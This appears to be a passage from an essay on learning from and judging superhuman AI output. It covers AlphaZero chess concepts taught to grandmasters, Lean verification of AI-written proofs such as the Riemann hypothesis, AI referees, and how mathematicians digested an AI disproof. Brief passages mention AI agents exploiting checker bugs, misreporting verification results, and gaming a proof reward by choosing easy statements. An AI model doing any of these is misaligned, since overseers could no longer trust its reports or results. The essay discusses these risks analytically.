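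*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, an earlier study, found many human concepts in AlphaZero's network, even though it had never seen a human game. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in its deeper layers. The deeper layers may contain better ideas than ours, or the same ideas in a form that is harder to detect.

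To find chess ideas that exist only in AlphaZero, Schut and colleagues used both its network and its search. The network takes a position, suggests moves and estimates who will win. The search then tries sequences of moves, called lines, and picks the most promising one.

Take a position in which AlphaZero prefers one line to another. At each step, every layer of the network turns the board into a long list of numbers, called activations. The method looks for a set of weights such that the weighted sum of these numbers is higher along the preferred line than along the rejected one. Mathematically, the weights form a vector *v*, or a direction in the space of activations, and the method solves

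minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*.

Here *z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ are the activations at step *t* of the preferred and the rejected line, and ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Keeping this sum small pushes most weights to zero, so the direction depends on as few of the network's numbers as possible. (The inequality needs some margin in practice, because weights that are all zero would otherwise satisfy it.)

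If the preferred line makes White's pieces more active with every move and the rejected line doesn't, a direction that tracks piece activity would satisfy the condition. For plans that aim to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also compared the preferred line with several rejected ones that branch off at different steps, which makes it less likely that a direction fits by chance.

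Nobody has to name the concept in advance, so the method can find ideas that people have no word for. But it assumes that each concept corresponds to a single direction in one layer, so it would miss ideas that the network stores in a more complicated way.

The researchers looked for new ideas in positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. Such disagreements probably reflect something the program learned late in training. To choose which layers of the network to search, they fed it 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games, then counted the independent directions in which the activations varied. In one deep layer, the count was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. In the layer that chooses moves, it was 6,771 for AlphaZero's games and 6,544 for the human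 games. These differences of 3% to 5% suggest that AlphaZero's games contain something human games lack, but not that it is useful.

### Choosing ideas that are new and teachable

The search produced many directions, but some represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To filter them, the researchers collected examples of each concept by looking for other positions in which AlphaZero's preferred line scored higher on the same direction, at every step, than a worse line did. Each position became a puzzle, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

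The researchers then tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero. This version could already play chess, but it chose the finished program's move in fewer than one in five of the concept's puzzles. They trained it on some of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained the same version on random positions from AlphaZero's games, because training on almost any positions from a much stronger player's games might help.

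Students learned much more from the concept's own puzzles than from random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of these puzzles, they performed as well on the concept as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. This stage of the selection removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

To test for novelty, the researchers tried to rebuild each remaining direction out of the main directions found in human games, and then out of the same number from AlphaZero's games. The novelty score is

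novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games.

A positive score means AlphaZero's games describe the concept better. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive no matter how many directions they used, which removed a further 27.1%. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

Many of the rejected directions may not have been worth learning, so their rejection doesn't show that people couldn't learn 98% of what AlphaZero knows. A positive score also doesn't prove that an idea is new to people, because the comparison covers grandmasters' games as AlphaZero's network represents them, and a grandmaster may know an idea that rarely appears in games.

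### Teaching four grandmasters

The students in the final experiment were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions at the time. Each studied three or four concepts, attempting about four puzzles per concept before the teaching and about four different ones afterwards. The researchers divided the puzzles between the two tests at random.

In the first phase, the grandmasters chose moves in a set of puzzles without help. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had calculated. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers didn't tell the grandmasters what the concepts were or which puzzles shared one. They avoided verbal explanations because they considered them too likely to go wrong, and because chess players are used to learning from themed puzzles.

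In one puzzle from early in a game, the grandmaster brought White's bishop out to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn in front of the king's future position, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn push mattered because, a few moves later in AlphaZero's planned line, White lets Black take the queen in return for a knight and a bishop, which is nine points for six by the usual count. This sacrifice leaves White better if the pawn has moved, because Black's king is vulnerable, but loses if it hasn't.

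Players know that provoking a weakness can be useful, and they know about queen sacrifices. But it was unusual to prepare the sacrifice so early, and for a lasting advantage instead of an immediate attack. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

All four grandmasters solved more puzzles the second time:

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
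|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. They called the ideas "clever" and "very interesting", and described one of the moves as "not natural".

### Did the grandmasters learn the ideas?

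This is a large gain from studying a dozen or so examples for people who were already among the best in the world, but it totals 11 puzzles. Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and say they would need a larger one to draw statistical conclusions.

The paper reports an average improvement of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. If scores change by whole puzzles, rising for eight concepts, staying the same for three and falling for two, an average gain of 0.85 means the usual standard error across concepts is at least 0.3. At best, the improvement is still statistically significant, but by a much narrower margin.

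The study also had no control group. Some puzzles may have been easier than others, and with only four per concept, random assignment doesn't reliably balance their difficulty. The grandmasters may also have become better at this kind of test, since the first test gave them practice with the format and the teaching phase repeatedly showed them that AlphaZero's answer was a quiet, odd-looking move. A clever test-taker could score higher by distrusting his first idea in every puzzle, without having learned any particular concept.

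The authors raise this possibility but reply that top players are harder to influence in this way because they routinely look for non-obvious moves. I find this only partly convincing, since one of these players solved none of 12 puzzles at first and so had plenty of reason to change his approach.

A controlled comparison could test whether grandmasters learn from the concept itself. Some would study AlphaZero's solutions to the concept's puzzles, and others would study its solutions to equally surprising positions unrelated to the concept. Both groups would then take the same test. If the first group did better, the difference would have to come from the concept. The researchers had already made this comparison with the student network, and the results make the same outcome plausible for grandmasters, but a network can pick up regularities that a person wouldn't notice.

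Even a well-controlled gain wouldn't fully establish understanding, because the players would also have to be able to explain their answers. The grandmasters did apply something they had learned to new positions, and one of them gave a sensible account of what AlphaZero's move achieved in a particular position. But it's unclear whether anyone could say what the puzzles for a concept had in common. The researchers, who could study the direction itself, concede that the common idea isn't immediately clear to them either. They found that one new concept is linked to the familiar ideas of gaining space and recapturing pieces, which is a start but not enough to teach the concept.

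A grandmaster can be skilled at finding good moves without being able to explain them, but the explanation matters for judging AI output. A player with only a feeling for AlphaZero's style might admire the queen sacrifice even when Black's pawn is still on its starting square, but one who knows why the sacrifice works can see that it fails there. In the test, players scored by agreeing with AlphaZero and never had to reject a move that resembled its ideas but was wrong.

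The experiment also ended with the third phase, so it doesn't show whether the grandmasters still remembered the ideas months later or ever used them to win a game. Its most useful result may be the method, which found ideas that nobody had named and selected those that another network could learn. At least some of the very best human players could probably use these ideas afterwards.

### Teams of a person and an engine

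Chess players tested whether people could add anything to an engine's play in "centaur" tournaments, where players could consult engines during the game. In 2005, two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament of this kind, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. The amateurs were apparently better at running the machines and deciding which to trust.

Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, compared the same players in ordinary tournaments, centaur tournaments and tournaments between engines. They concluded that adopting AI made people's traditional chess abilities obsolete as a source of advantage. This fits the story of the amateurs, but it concerns which people did well, so a team can still benefit from a good operator even if it makes no difference whether the operator is a grandmaster.

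The evidence doesn't support a precise date for when human partners stopped adding any strength to chess engines. The best engines matched the best players' ratings by 2006, but a weaker partner can still help a stronger one by catching its occasional mistakes. A proper test would have one engine on one computer play many games against the same opponents, with and without a human partner. Tournament results can't replace this test because teams differ in their hardware, software and the time they put in. Strong engines also draw many of their games with each other, so a small human contribution would be difficult to detect. Given a gap of 700 Elo points, it is reasonable to think that people now add little or nothing in ordinary play.

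A good study of such teams would be valuable beyond chess. When two engines recommend different moves and a person picks one, the person is judging between two players stronger than any human. If people's choices won more games than random choices would, their evaluation ceiling would be above their own level of play, at least with engines to consult. A team's strong play alone doesn't show this, because the team would play almost as well if the person always accepted the first engine's move.

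### Learning from a model that can talk

The grandmasters could only see AlphaZero's moves and couldn't question it. Schut and colleagues suggest letting people try their own moves against the program during the lesson, so they can see why those moves fail. Evidence from Go supports this, because Korean professionals improved mainly once they had programs that responded to their own moves.

Language models can go further and discuss their answers. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose using such conversations to teach people what models know. Been Kim, the first author, also worked on the AlphaZero study. Most interpretability research, including that study, inspects a network's internals. In what the paper calls agentic interpretability, the model actively helps by working out what the person already understands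 and adapting its explanations as they talk, while the person comes to understand the model better. The researchers hope people can learn superhuman concepts this way instead of falling ever further behind.

In chess, this might mean that a grandmaster who missed the bishop's detour could ask the model what was wrong with going straight to the better square. The model would point to Black's pawn, and then perhaps set up a position in which the pawn had not moved, to test whether he would still sacrifice the queen. With puzzles alone, he has to work out for himself why the pawn matters.

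The approach depends on the model's cooperation. Kim and colleagues say that it may be less suitable for high-stakes safety work where a model might be deceptive, and that it may give up completeness in exchange for interaction. Unlike a direction found in AlphaZero's activations, an explanation given in conversation is something the model has said, so the person has to judge whether it is true. This is easiest in fields like chess, where the person can check the explanation by playing out the line.

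Such teaching is also hard to evaluate. The person's replies shape what the model explains next, so every learner gets a different lesson, and Kim and colleagues describe the human as "entangled" in the method. Researchers could still test everyone afterwards on the same new problems, without the model. Such problems are easy to make in chess because an engine can supply the answers, but if the model taught an idea about economics or AI research that no person had had before, someone would first have to find out whether it was right.

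## Checking a proof by machine without understanding it

If an AI writes a proof in a language that a computer can check, people can rely on the theorem before any of them understand the argument. This happened in November 2026 with the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics at the time. People didn't need better judgement first, but they did need a checker they could trust and a formal statement that meant what they thought it meant.

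### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians write ordinary proofs for other mathematicians and skip steps the reader can fill in, but a formal proof includes every step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof is checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, which takes so many steps that computers generally do the checking. Until recently people had to write formal proofs themselves, and the one for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

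Anthropic's proof is in Lean, the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians. Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013, while at Microsoft. Volunteers and researchers have since built Mathlib, a Lean library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions that new proofs can use.

Lean's home page includes this short theorem about factorials:

```
theorem factorial_pos : ∀ n, 0 < n ! := by
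  intro n; induction n <;> grind [factorial]
```

The text before `:=` is the statement to be proved, that *n*! is greater than 0 for every natural number *n*. The rest gives the steps of the proof, which are to take any *n*, argue by induction, and use a program called `grind` to finish both cases from the definition of a factorial. The page defines 0! as 1 and (*n* + 1)! as (*n* + 1) × *n*!. In the first case, 0! is 1, which is positive. In the second, *n*! is positive by assumption, and multiplying it by *n* + 1 keeps it positive.

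Nobody has to trust `grind`, because running the recipe produces a proof with every step spelled out, and a small program called the kernel checks that proof. In Lean's logic, a statement is a type, roughly a kind of object, and a proof is an object of that type. The kernel uses fixed rules to work out the object's type and accepts the proof only if that type matches the statement. If `grind` has a bug or an AI writes nonsense, the proof fails, and a false theorem can get through only if the kernel also has a bug.

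Proofs also need starting points, called axioms, and most mathematics in Lean uses only three. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. Another lets a proof pick an element from any collection that isn't empty. The last lets a proof treat related objects as the same, as people do with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4. A file can add more axioms, including false ones, or use the keyword `sorry` in place of a missing proof. Lean can list everything a theorem depends on, so both are easy to spot.

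A malicious file could still interfere with how Lean reads the statement. Lean's manual recommends a tool called comparator for high-risk cases. Someone first writes the statement in a separate, trusted file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in isolation, exports it as plain data, and runs the kernel on the export. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, a theorem that passes matches the statement in the trusted file and uses only permitted axioms.

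### What people still have to judge

The kernel doesn't check whether a formal statement is the theorem people wanted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by and for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem: if *n* is at least 3, no natural numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*. This looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

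That slip does little harm, because any attempt to prove the statement will fail. A mistake that makes the statement true but too easy to prove is worse. For instance, if the statement's conditions contradict each other, it applies to nothing, and the checker will accept a trivial proof. Or if someone defined *n*! as 1 for every *n*, the theorem that *n*! is always positive would still be provable, but it would not be about factorials.

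Checking the definitions can be a lot of work. When the Xena post appeared, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needed over 10,000 lines of definitions and supporting code beyond what Mathlib contained. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on around 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in a library written by AI. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

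According to the post, the strongest evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly is that its system could prove it. This argument is reasonable, but it rules out only some mistakes. If a faulty definition left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. But a definition loose enough to admit extra groups would make the theorem easier to prove, so a successful proof would not reveal the mistake.

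The checker can also be wrong. In August 2026, de Moura published two reports on bugs in the Lean kernel. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) says that AI agents are very effective at finding such bugs. Some people worried that an AI asked for a hard proof might exploit a bug instead of finding a valid proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that he has never seen an agent try this unless told to.

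The usual protection against a faulty checker is to run several written by different programmers, who are unlikely to have made the same mistake. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, went further and had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, write a checker called con-leche together with a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem. He then used AI to translate con-leche into a second programming language, in case the compiler for the first had a fault, and called the translation con-ron.

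There is some circularity here, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound. (The proof also assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, which hardly any mathematician doubts.) But a false theorem could get past both programs only if con-leche had a flaw that let the theorem through and the kernel had accepted the soundness proof despite that flaw. This is far less likely than a bug in a single program.

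### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs and encodes how the prime numbers are spread out. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that its other zeros all have real part 1/2, which would put them on a single line in the complex plane.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that he posted a four-page note and no paper. The proof was a Lean library of about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that he had also tried an AI-written version in ordinary language, which ran to more than 250,000 pages and which he called "slop". Mathematicians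 disagree about whether a proof that nobody can read solves the problem, but they could check it in Lean straight away.

The following day, the people who develop Lean and Mathlib declared full confidence in the proof. Their joint statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), has the endorsement of the two organisations that support the software, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative. It answers the four questions that the Xena post had set out nine days earlier:

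1. Is the formal statement correct? It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported proof.
3. Does the code prove that statement? Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools, comparator and a comparison mode of con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.
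4. Is the proof valid? Lean's official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers by third parties, in different programming languages, all checked the exported proof. Since the export is only data, malicious code hidden in the library could not affect these runs.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records the state of the checks late on the day of the announcement. The theorem depends only on the three standard axioms. An independently written kernel called nanoda accepted the full proof in about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took just over three minutes on 64. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean declined the proof rather than rejecting it, because it used a construction they didn't support. A newer version of con-leche accepted it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*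 (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that a separate check on computers at the University of Waterloo also found no errors.

Claude worked on the proof and wrote con-leche, and both Sutherland and Rubinstein ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. But ordinary programs produced the verdicts, and other people could run them on the same files. Claude could have misreported a result to one person, but it could hardly have done so to everyone who repeated the check.

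The formal statement takes two lines. It means that if *s* is a complex number where the zeta function equals zero, and *s* is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. (The zeta function normally has no value at 1.) *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes this part of Mathlib and includes a formal statement of the hypothesis. The statement therefore predates the proof by more than a year, so nobody could have adjusted it to make Alpöge's task easier.

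A person who wants to judge this proof therefore needs to understand two lines of Lean and the definition of the zeta function, and to have a large computer. The proof's length and difficulty add only to the computer's work. An expert would normally need months or years to read an ordinary proof of this difficulty. This proof is a counterexample to the assumption, made in the argument about fixed evaluators, that more advanced AI output is harder to judge.

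In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman objects that believing a result because Lean verified it is basically an appeal to authority. He believes such results but wouldn't say he knows they are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. Almost everyone who accepts the Riemann proof is in the same position, and his objection fairly describes what the check leaves out. But a sceptic can repeat a Lean check on a rented computer, while very few people could repeat an expert's reading of a difficult paper.

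### Results released mainly as prose

On 6 October, six weeks before Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI released a much larger body of mathematics in a less reliable form. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports 722 preprints on 372 problems, many of which have more than one paper. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an unreleased model produced them, using on average about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The company presented 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026).

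OpenAI withdrew three of the preprints within 24 hours because of a sign error. None of the three had a Lean proof, and a kernel catches this kind of error. Leech and colleagues counted 14 more papers that needed repairs by 10 October, while Visser (2026), in *Primes between 8th powers?*, counted 12 by 14 October. Leech and colleagues point out that repairs are normal in research mathematics, and both counts are small next to 722, but they include only the errors found in the first week or so. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) notes that OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs "could have issues".

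Between 40% and 45% of the papers came with Lean code, depending on the count. Leech and colleagues describe 42% as having complete certificates of correctness, which seems too generous. Xena's author looked at 290 theorems with Lean code and found that in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the same paper. The code for the other 250 or so theorems does state the main result. In mid-November nobody had systematically checked whether those statements were right, although the author had no reason to expect problems.

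Visser's caution about the release shows why the formal statement matters so much. One of OpenAI's results was a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, in which no zero has a real part above 7/8. Visser derived consequences from it, such as that there is always a prime between *n*⁸ and (*n* + 1)⁸, but made them conditional on the result being right, partly because AI translation into Lean isn't always reliable. For this theorem the worry was probably excessive, because the formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own zeta function. Alpöge's proof of the full hypothesis, which implies the weaker form, settled the matter five weeks later.

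### When the Lean proof and the paper differ

Translation errors can also affect the argument, even if the theorem's statement is translated correctly. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish two tasks that are easy to confuse. An AI may look for any Lean proof of a theorem, using a written proof as a guide, or it may try to translate the written proof faithfully. Success at the first task doesn't show that the written proof is correct, because the AI can replace a wrong step with one that works, and the Lean code will compile.

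Bastounis and colleagues' main example is OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI proved that when an outside force acts on the fluid, a solution can "blow up", meaning it stops being well behaved after a finite time. Bastounis and colleagues show that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. The mismatch alone doesn't cast doubt on the theorem, provided the formal statement is right. But a mathematician who studies the written proof to learn why the theorem holds may be studying an argument that no machine has checked.

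They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given computer program will ever stop. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, so none can translate every possible text faithfully. But the result concerns the most awkward possible texts, so it doesn't show how often an AI mistranslates a typical paper.

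Some mathematicians have responded by building on the Lean proof instead of the written one. Kimura (2026), in *Imaginary Quadratic Fields of Class Number at Most 2000*, used an OpenAI result to list all 16,453,493 of these fields, which are a kind of number system. Class number is a measure of their complexity, and earlier complete lists that relied on no unproved hypothesis had apparently stopped at 100. OpenAI's Lean code handles one step differently from its paper. Kimura worked from the code, so his theorems don't depend on whether the paper is correct. Two kernels checked the new Lean proofs, but his final list also depends on a computer search and older tables, neither of which has a formal proof.

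### AI referees

When there is no Lean proof, an AI can check the prose proof for mistakes, as a journal referee would. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a system called OSVerify, in which one AI agent proposes possible errors and another tests whether each is real. A single agent doing both might leave out possible errors it couldn't confirm, or report everything that looked odd.

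In one test, three strong AI systems reviewed a number theory manuscript over 12 rounds and found no error. OSVerify then found one, although it ran on an OpenAI model older than the newest of the three reviewers. Liu's group ran OSVerify on 11 of OpenAI's October preprints, and in every one it found mistakes that OpenAI's model had overlooked.

Most of the October theorems could still be true. A mistake in a proof may invalidate the theorem or take one line to fix, and 11 papers are a small part of the release. Liu helped develop these systems and selected the cases for his comparison, so the cases probably show OSVerify at its best. A fairer test would plant known errors in some proofs, leave others intact, and count both the errors caught and the false alarms.

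Even so, the 12 failed rounds are a warning about relying on an AI referee that reports no mistakes. If each round had independently had an even chance of catching the error, all 12 would have missed it only about once in 4,000 times. The reviewers were evidently much worse than that at finding this error, or they shared a blind spot, so more rounds would have added little. A mathematician can check a specific mistake that an AI referee reports, but has nothing to check when it reports none. A kernel's acceptance is much stronger evidence because it means every step followed the rules.

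Referees can also combine the two methods by translating a suspect proof into Lean and seeing which steps fail. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) describes a rival 940-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI. About ninety people and their coding agents formalised it and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also found that the whole argument depended on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself. Translation errors matter less here, because a person can check any step flagged as faulty against the original page.

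### Outside mathematics

Computer programs are the most natural place to use formal proofs outside mathematics, because their behaviour follows fixed rules. According to Lean's timeline, Amazon uses code from the SampCert library in a service for analysing shared data. The code adds random noise to protect people's privacy, and Lean proofs show that it meets a mathematical definition of privacy. NASA JPL's *Zero-Axiom Policy* describes a project in which every function has a proof that it will eventually finish running. But a function can finish and still return the wrong answer, so each further property needs its own statement and proof.

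Most software has no short description of what it should do. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a blogging website written entirely in Lean, with a few properties proved and the rest checked by ordinary tests. It concludes that such a site can only partly be made correct by construction. People can say fairly precisely what they want from a website's database, but not from its layout.

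Formal proof is most useful to an evaluator when the statement is much simpler than the thing it certifies. With the Riemann hypothesis, the evaluator could read two lines instead of 17 million. If a program's specification, meaning a complete description of the program, is nearly as long as the program itself, checking it saves little effort and the checker may miss just as many mistakes. In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, Lorica (2026) interviewed de Moura about the growing importance of specifications now that AI writes so much code.

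It also matters who writes the statements to be proved. A developer can safely train a model by rewarding it for proofs that pass the kernel, without any human ratings, as long as the model can't choose the statements. A model that writes its own statements could earn the same reward by proving something easy that only looks like what people asked for. Someone would then have to judge the statements, and those judgments would have the same weaknesses as human ratings.

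Nobody knows how to write down what "correct" means for an economic policy or a research plan, but it may still be possible to certify part of the reasoning. For example, an AI could prove that a tax raises revenue in a particular model of the economy. The proof would be about the model, not the economy itself, much as OpenAI's proof is about the Navier–Stokes equations and not about water. Someone would still have to judge whether the model is enough like the real economy for the proof to matter.

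## How mathematicians come to understand proofs found by AI

After Lean accepted Alpöge's proof, mathematicians knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true, but almost none could say why. In a 1994 essay, the mathematician William Thurston argued that mathematical work should be judged by whether it "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math", not by how many theorems it produces. Terence Tao (2026) quotes the passage in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* and finds it just as relevant today.

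By this standard, people understand a proof when they can explain why the result holds, simplify the argument and use its ideas on other problems. Mathematicians call the process of reaching this understanding "digestion". They have tried to digest several AI proofs since May 2026, and have made the most progress with short proofs that combine familiar ideas.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing gives nearly 2*n* pairs, because each point has four neighbours and each pair involves two points. Erdős got more pairs by shrinking the grid so that a longer distance became one unit. If one grid point is *a* steps across and *b* steps up from another, the distance between them is √(*a*² + *b*²) steps. Since 65 is both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4², a point well inside the grid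 has 16 others at a distance of √65 steps. Making that distance one unit gives nearly 8*n* pairs.

Larger grids have room for numbers that can be written as a sum of two squares in more ways, so the number of pairs per point keeps rising, but more slowly than any fixed power of *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that for any ε > 0, a large enough set always has fewer than *n*^(1+ε) pairs. He eventually offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. The best proven upper limit, a constant times *n*^(4/3), dates from 1984.

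In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Its proof shows that for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with at least *n*^(1+ε) pairs exactly one unit apart. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the proof, followed by comments from each of its nine authors.

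### The model's idea

You can treat the grid point *a* steps across and *b* steps up as the complex number *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. Some ordinary primes factor further in this number system. For example, 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4*i*)/5, which is one unit from zero, so adding it to any point moves that point exactly one unit. For each prime that factors this way, either factor can be the numerator, so more primes give more one-unit moves. Erdős's construction in effect uses more and more primes. But each new prime is larger than the last, so the grid has to grow quickly to fit the new moves.

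The model instead kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. It used number fields, which are larger systems made by adding roots of polynomials to the ordinary fractions. The degree of a field measures how far it extends the fractions. In a field of high degree, one ordinary prime can split into many factors, which gives many separate choices. For a suitable sequence of fields, the number of one-unit moves grows exponentially with the degree.

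The number of points grows exponentially too, so the result depends on how the two rates compare. Write *f* for half the degree. The construction gives at most *N*^*f* points and at least about *M*^*f* pairs one unit apart, where *M* is slightly larger than *N* and neither changes with *f*. The exponent is then at least

log *M* / log *N*,

which is above 1 and stays the same as the sets grow. For Erdős's grid, the exponent sinks towards 1.

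The points still have to fit in a plane. Each number in one of these fields has *f* different positions in the plane, depending on which roots of the polynomials you choose. The construction takes the numbers whose positions all lie within a circle of fixed size, then draws only one position for each number. It uses fields in which a number that is one unit from zero in one position is one unit from zero in all of them. Adding such a number to another therefore moves each of the other's positions by one unit, so none can end up more than one unit outside the circle.

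Larger fields also tend to be more complicated, in ways that can cancel out the gain. The model avoided this by using infinite towers of fields, in which each field contains the one before and the complications stay limited. Golod and Shafarevich showed in the 1960s how to build such towers.

### What nine mathematicians changed

The model's proof was valid, and someone had already used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the writing. But the argument was harder than necessary. It used many primes, once each, so it required a tower in which all those primes split while the complications stayed small. Ensuring both required a careful count of how many primes could be controlled at once.

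After reading the proof, Will Sawin saw that a single prime is enough if you use it repeatedly. Each pair of factors gives two choices if you use the prime once, but *k* + 1 if you use it up to *k* times. You can therefore raise *k* until the gain is larger than the losses. The digested proof uses the prime 101.

It also uses simpler towers. The model built fields whose degrees grow by factors of 3, and its recorded reasoning mentions possible "nuisances" with factors of 2. Alon and colleagues found that factors of 2 work and are slightly easier to write down.

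Mathematicians simplified the argument further by reading the literature. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had already built towers in which infinitely many primes split, so the model's careful counting was unnecessary. The method for finding one-unit moves resembles one that Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used for a different purpose. Others had used such towers to design codes and pack spheres. The model's paper didn't properly cite this earlier work. The new step was to apply fields of ever-increasing degree to points in a plane.

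The digested proof takes only a few pages and refutes the conjecture, but its exponent is only about 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸. The extra factor *n*^ε doesn't reach 2 until *n* has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. The exponent is so close to 1 because the proof uses simple numbers rather than efficient ones. In this version, *k* is about 7.6 × 10¹⁷. Senger (2026) reports in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* that Sawin raised the exponent to 1.014114 in a separate paper. The note is dated 27 May, so people had digested the idea and greatly improved the result within weeks.

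### What they learned from it

Sawin's comments explain why people had missed the construction. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one larger number field and take more and more points from it, but this gives Erdős's bound again, whichever field you choose. Because the choice of field appears not to matter, people had no reason to try a sequence of fields. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using number fields of bounded degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but found it "very scary" because there are so many quantities to keep track of and such attempts often fail.

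Sawin also tried to apply the idea to two related problems: finding how few different distances *n* points can have between them, and the unit distance problem in three dimensions. In both, he found that the gain from splitting primes is too small to overcome the losses. He could not have worked this out just by memorising the proof. Together with the better exponent, this is good evidence of understanding as defined earlier, because Sawin could both explain the idea and tell where it stops working.

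Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians anything new about the problem, and answered with a "moderated yes". They now know that deep number theory is much more relevant to such questions than they suspected. But the proof introduced no new geometric tools, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have required.

Timothy Gowers proposed measuring how hard a proof is to find by how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints take *k* bits to write down and the expert then needs time *t*, the difficulty is roughly 2^*k* + *t*. The first term is 2^*k* because an expert without hints could try every sequence of *k* bits. For the unit distance problem, Gowers thinks the list of hints is fairly short. It would start with "look for a counterexample", followed by a suggestion to generalise Erdős's grid, and then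 Sawin's hint to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small.

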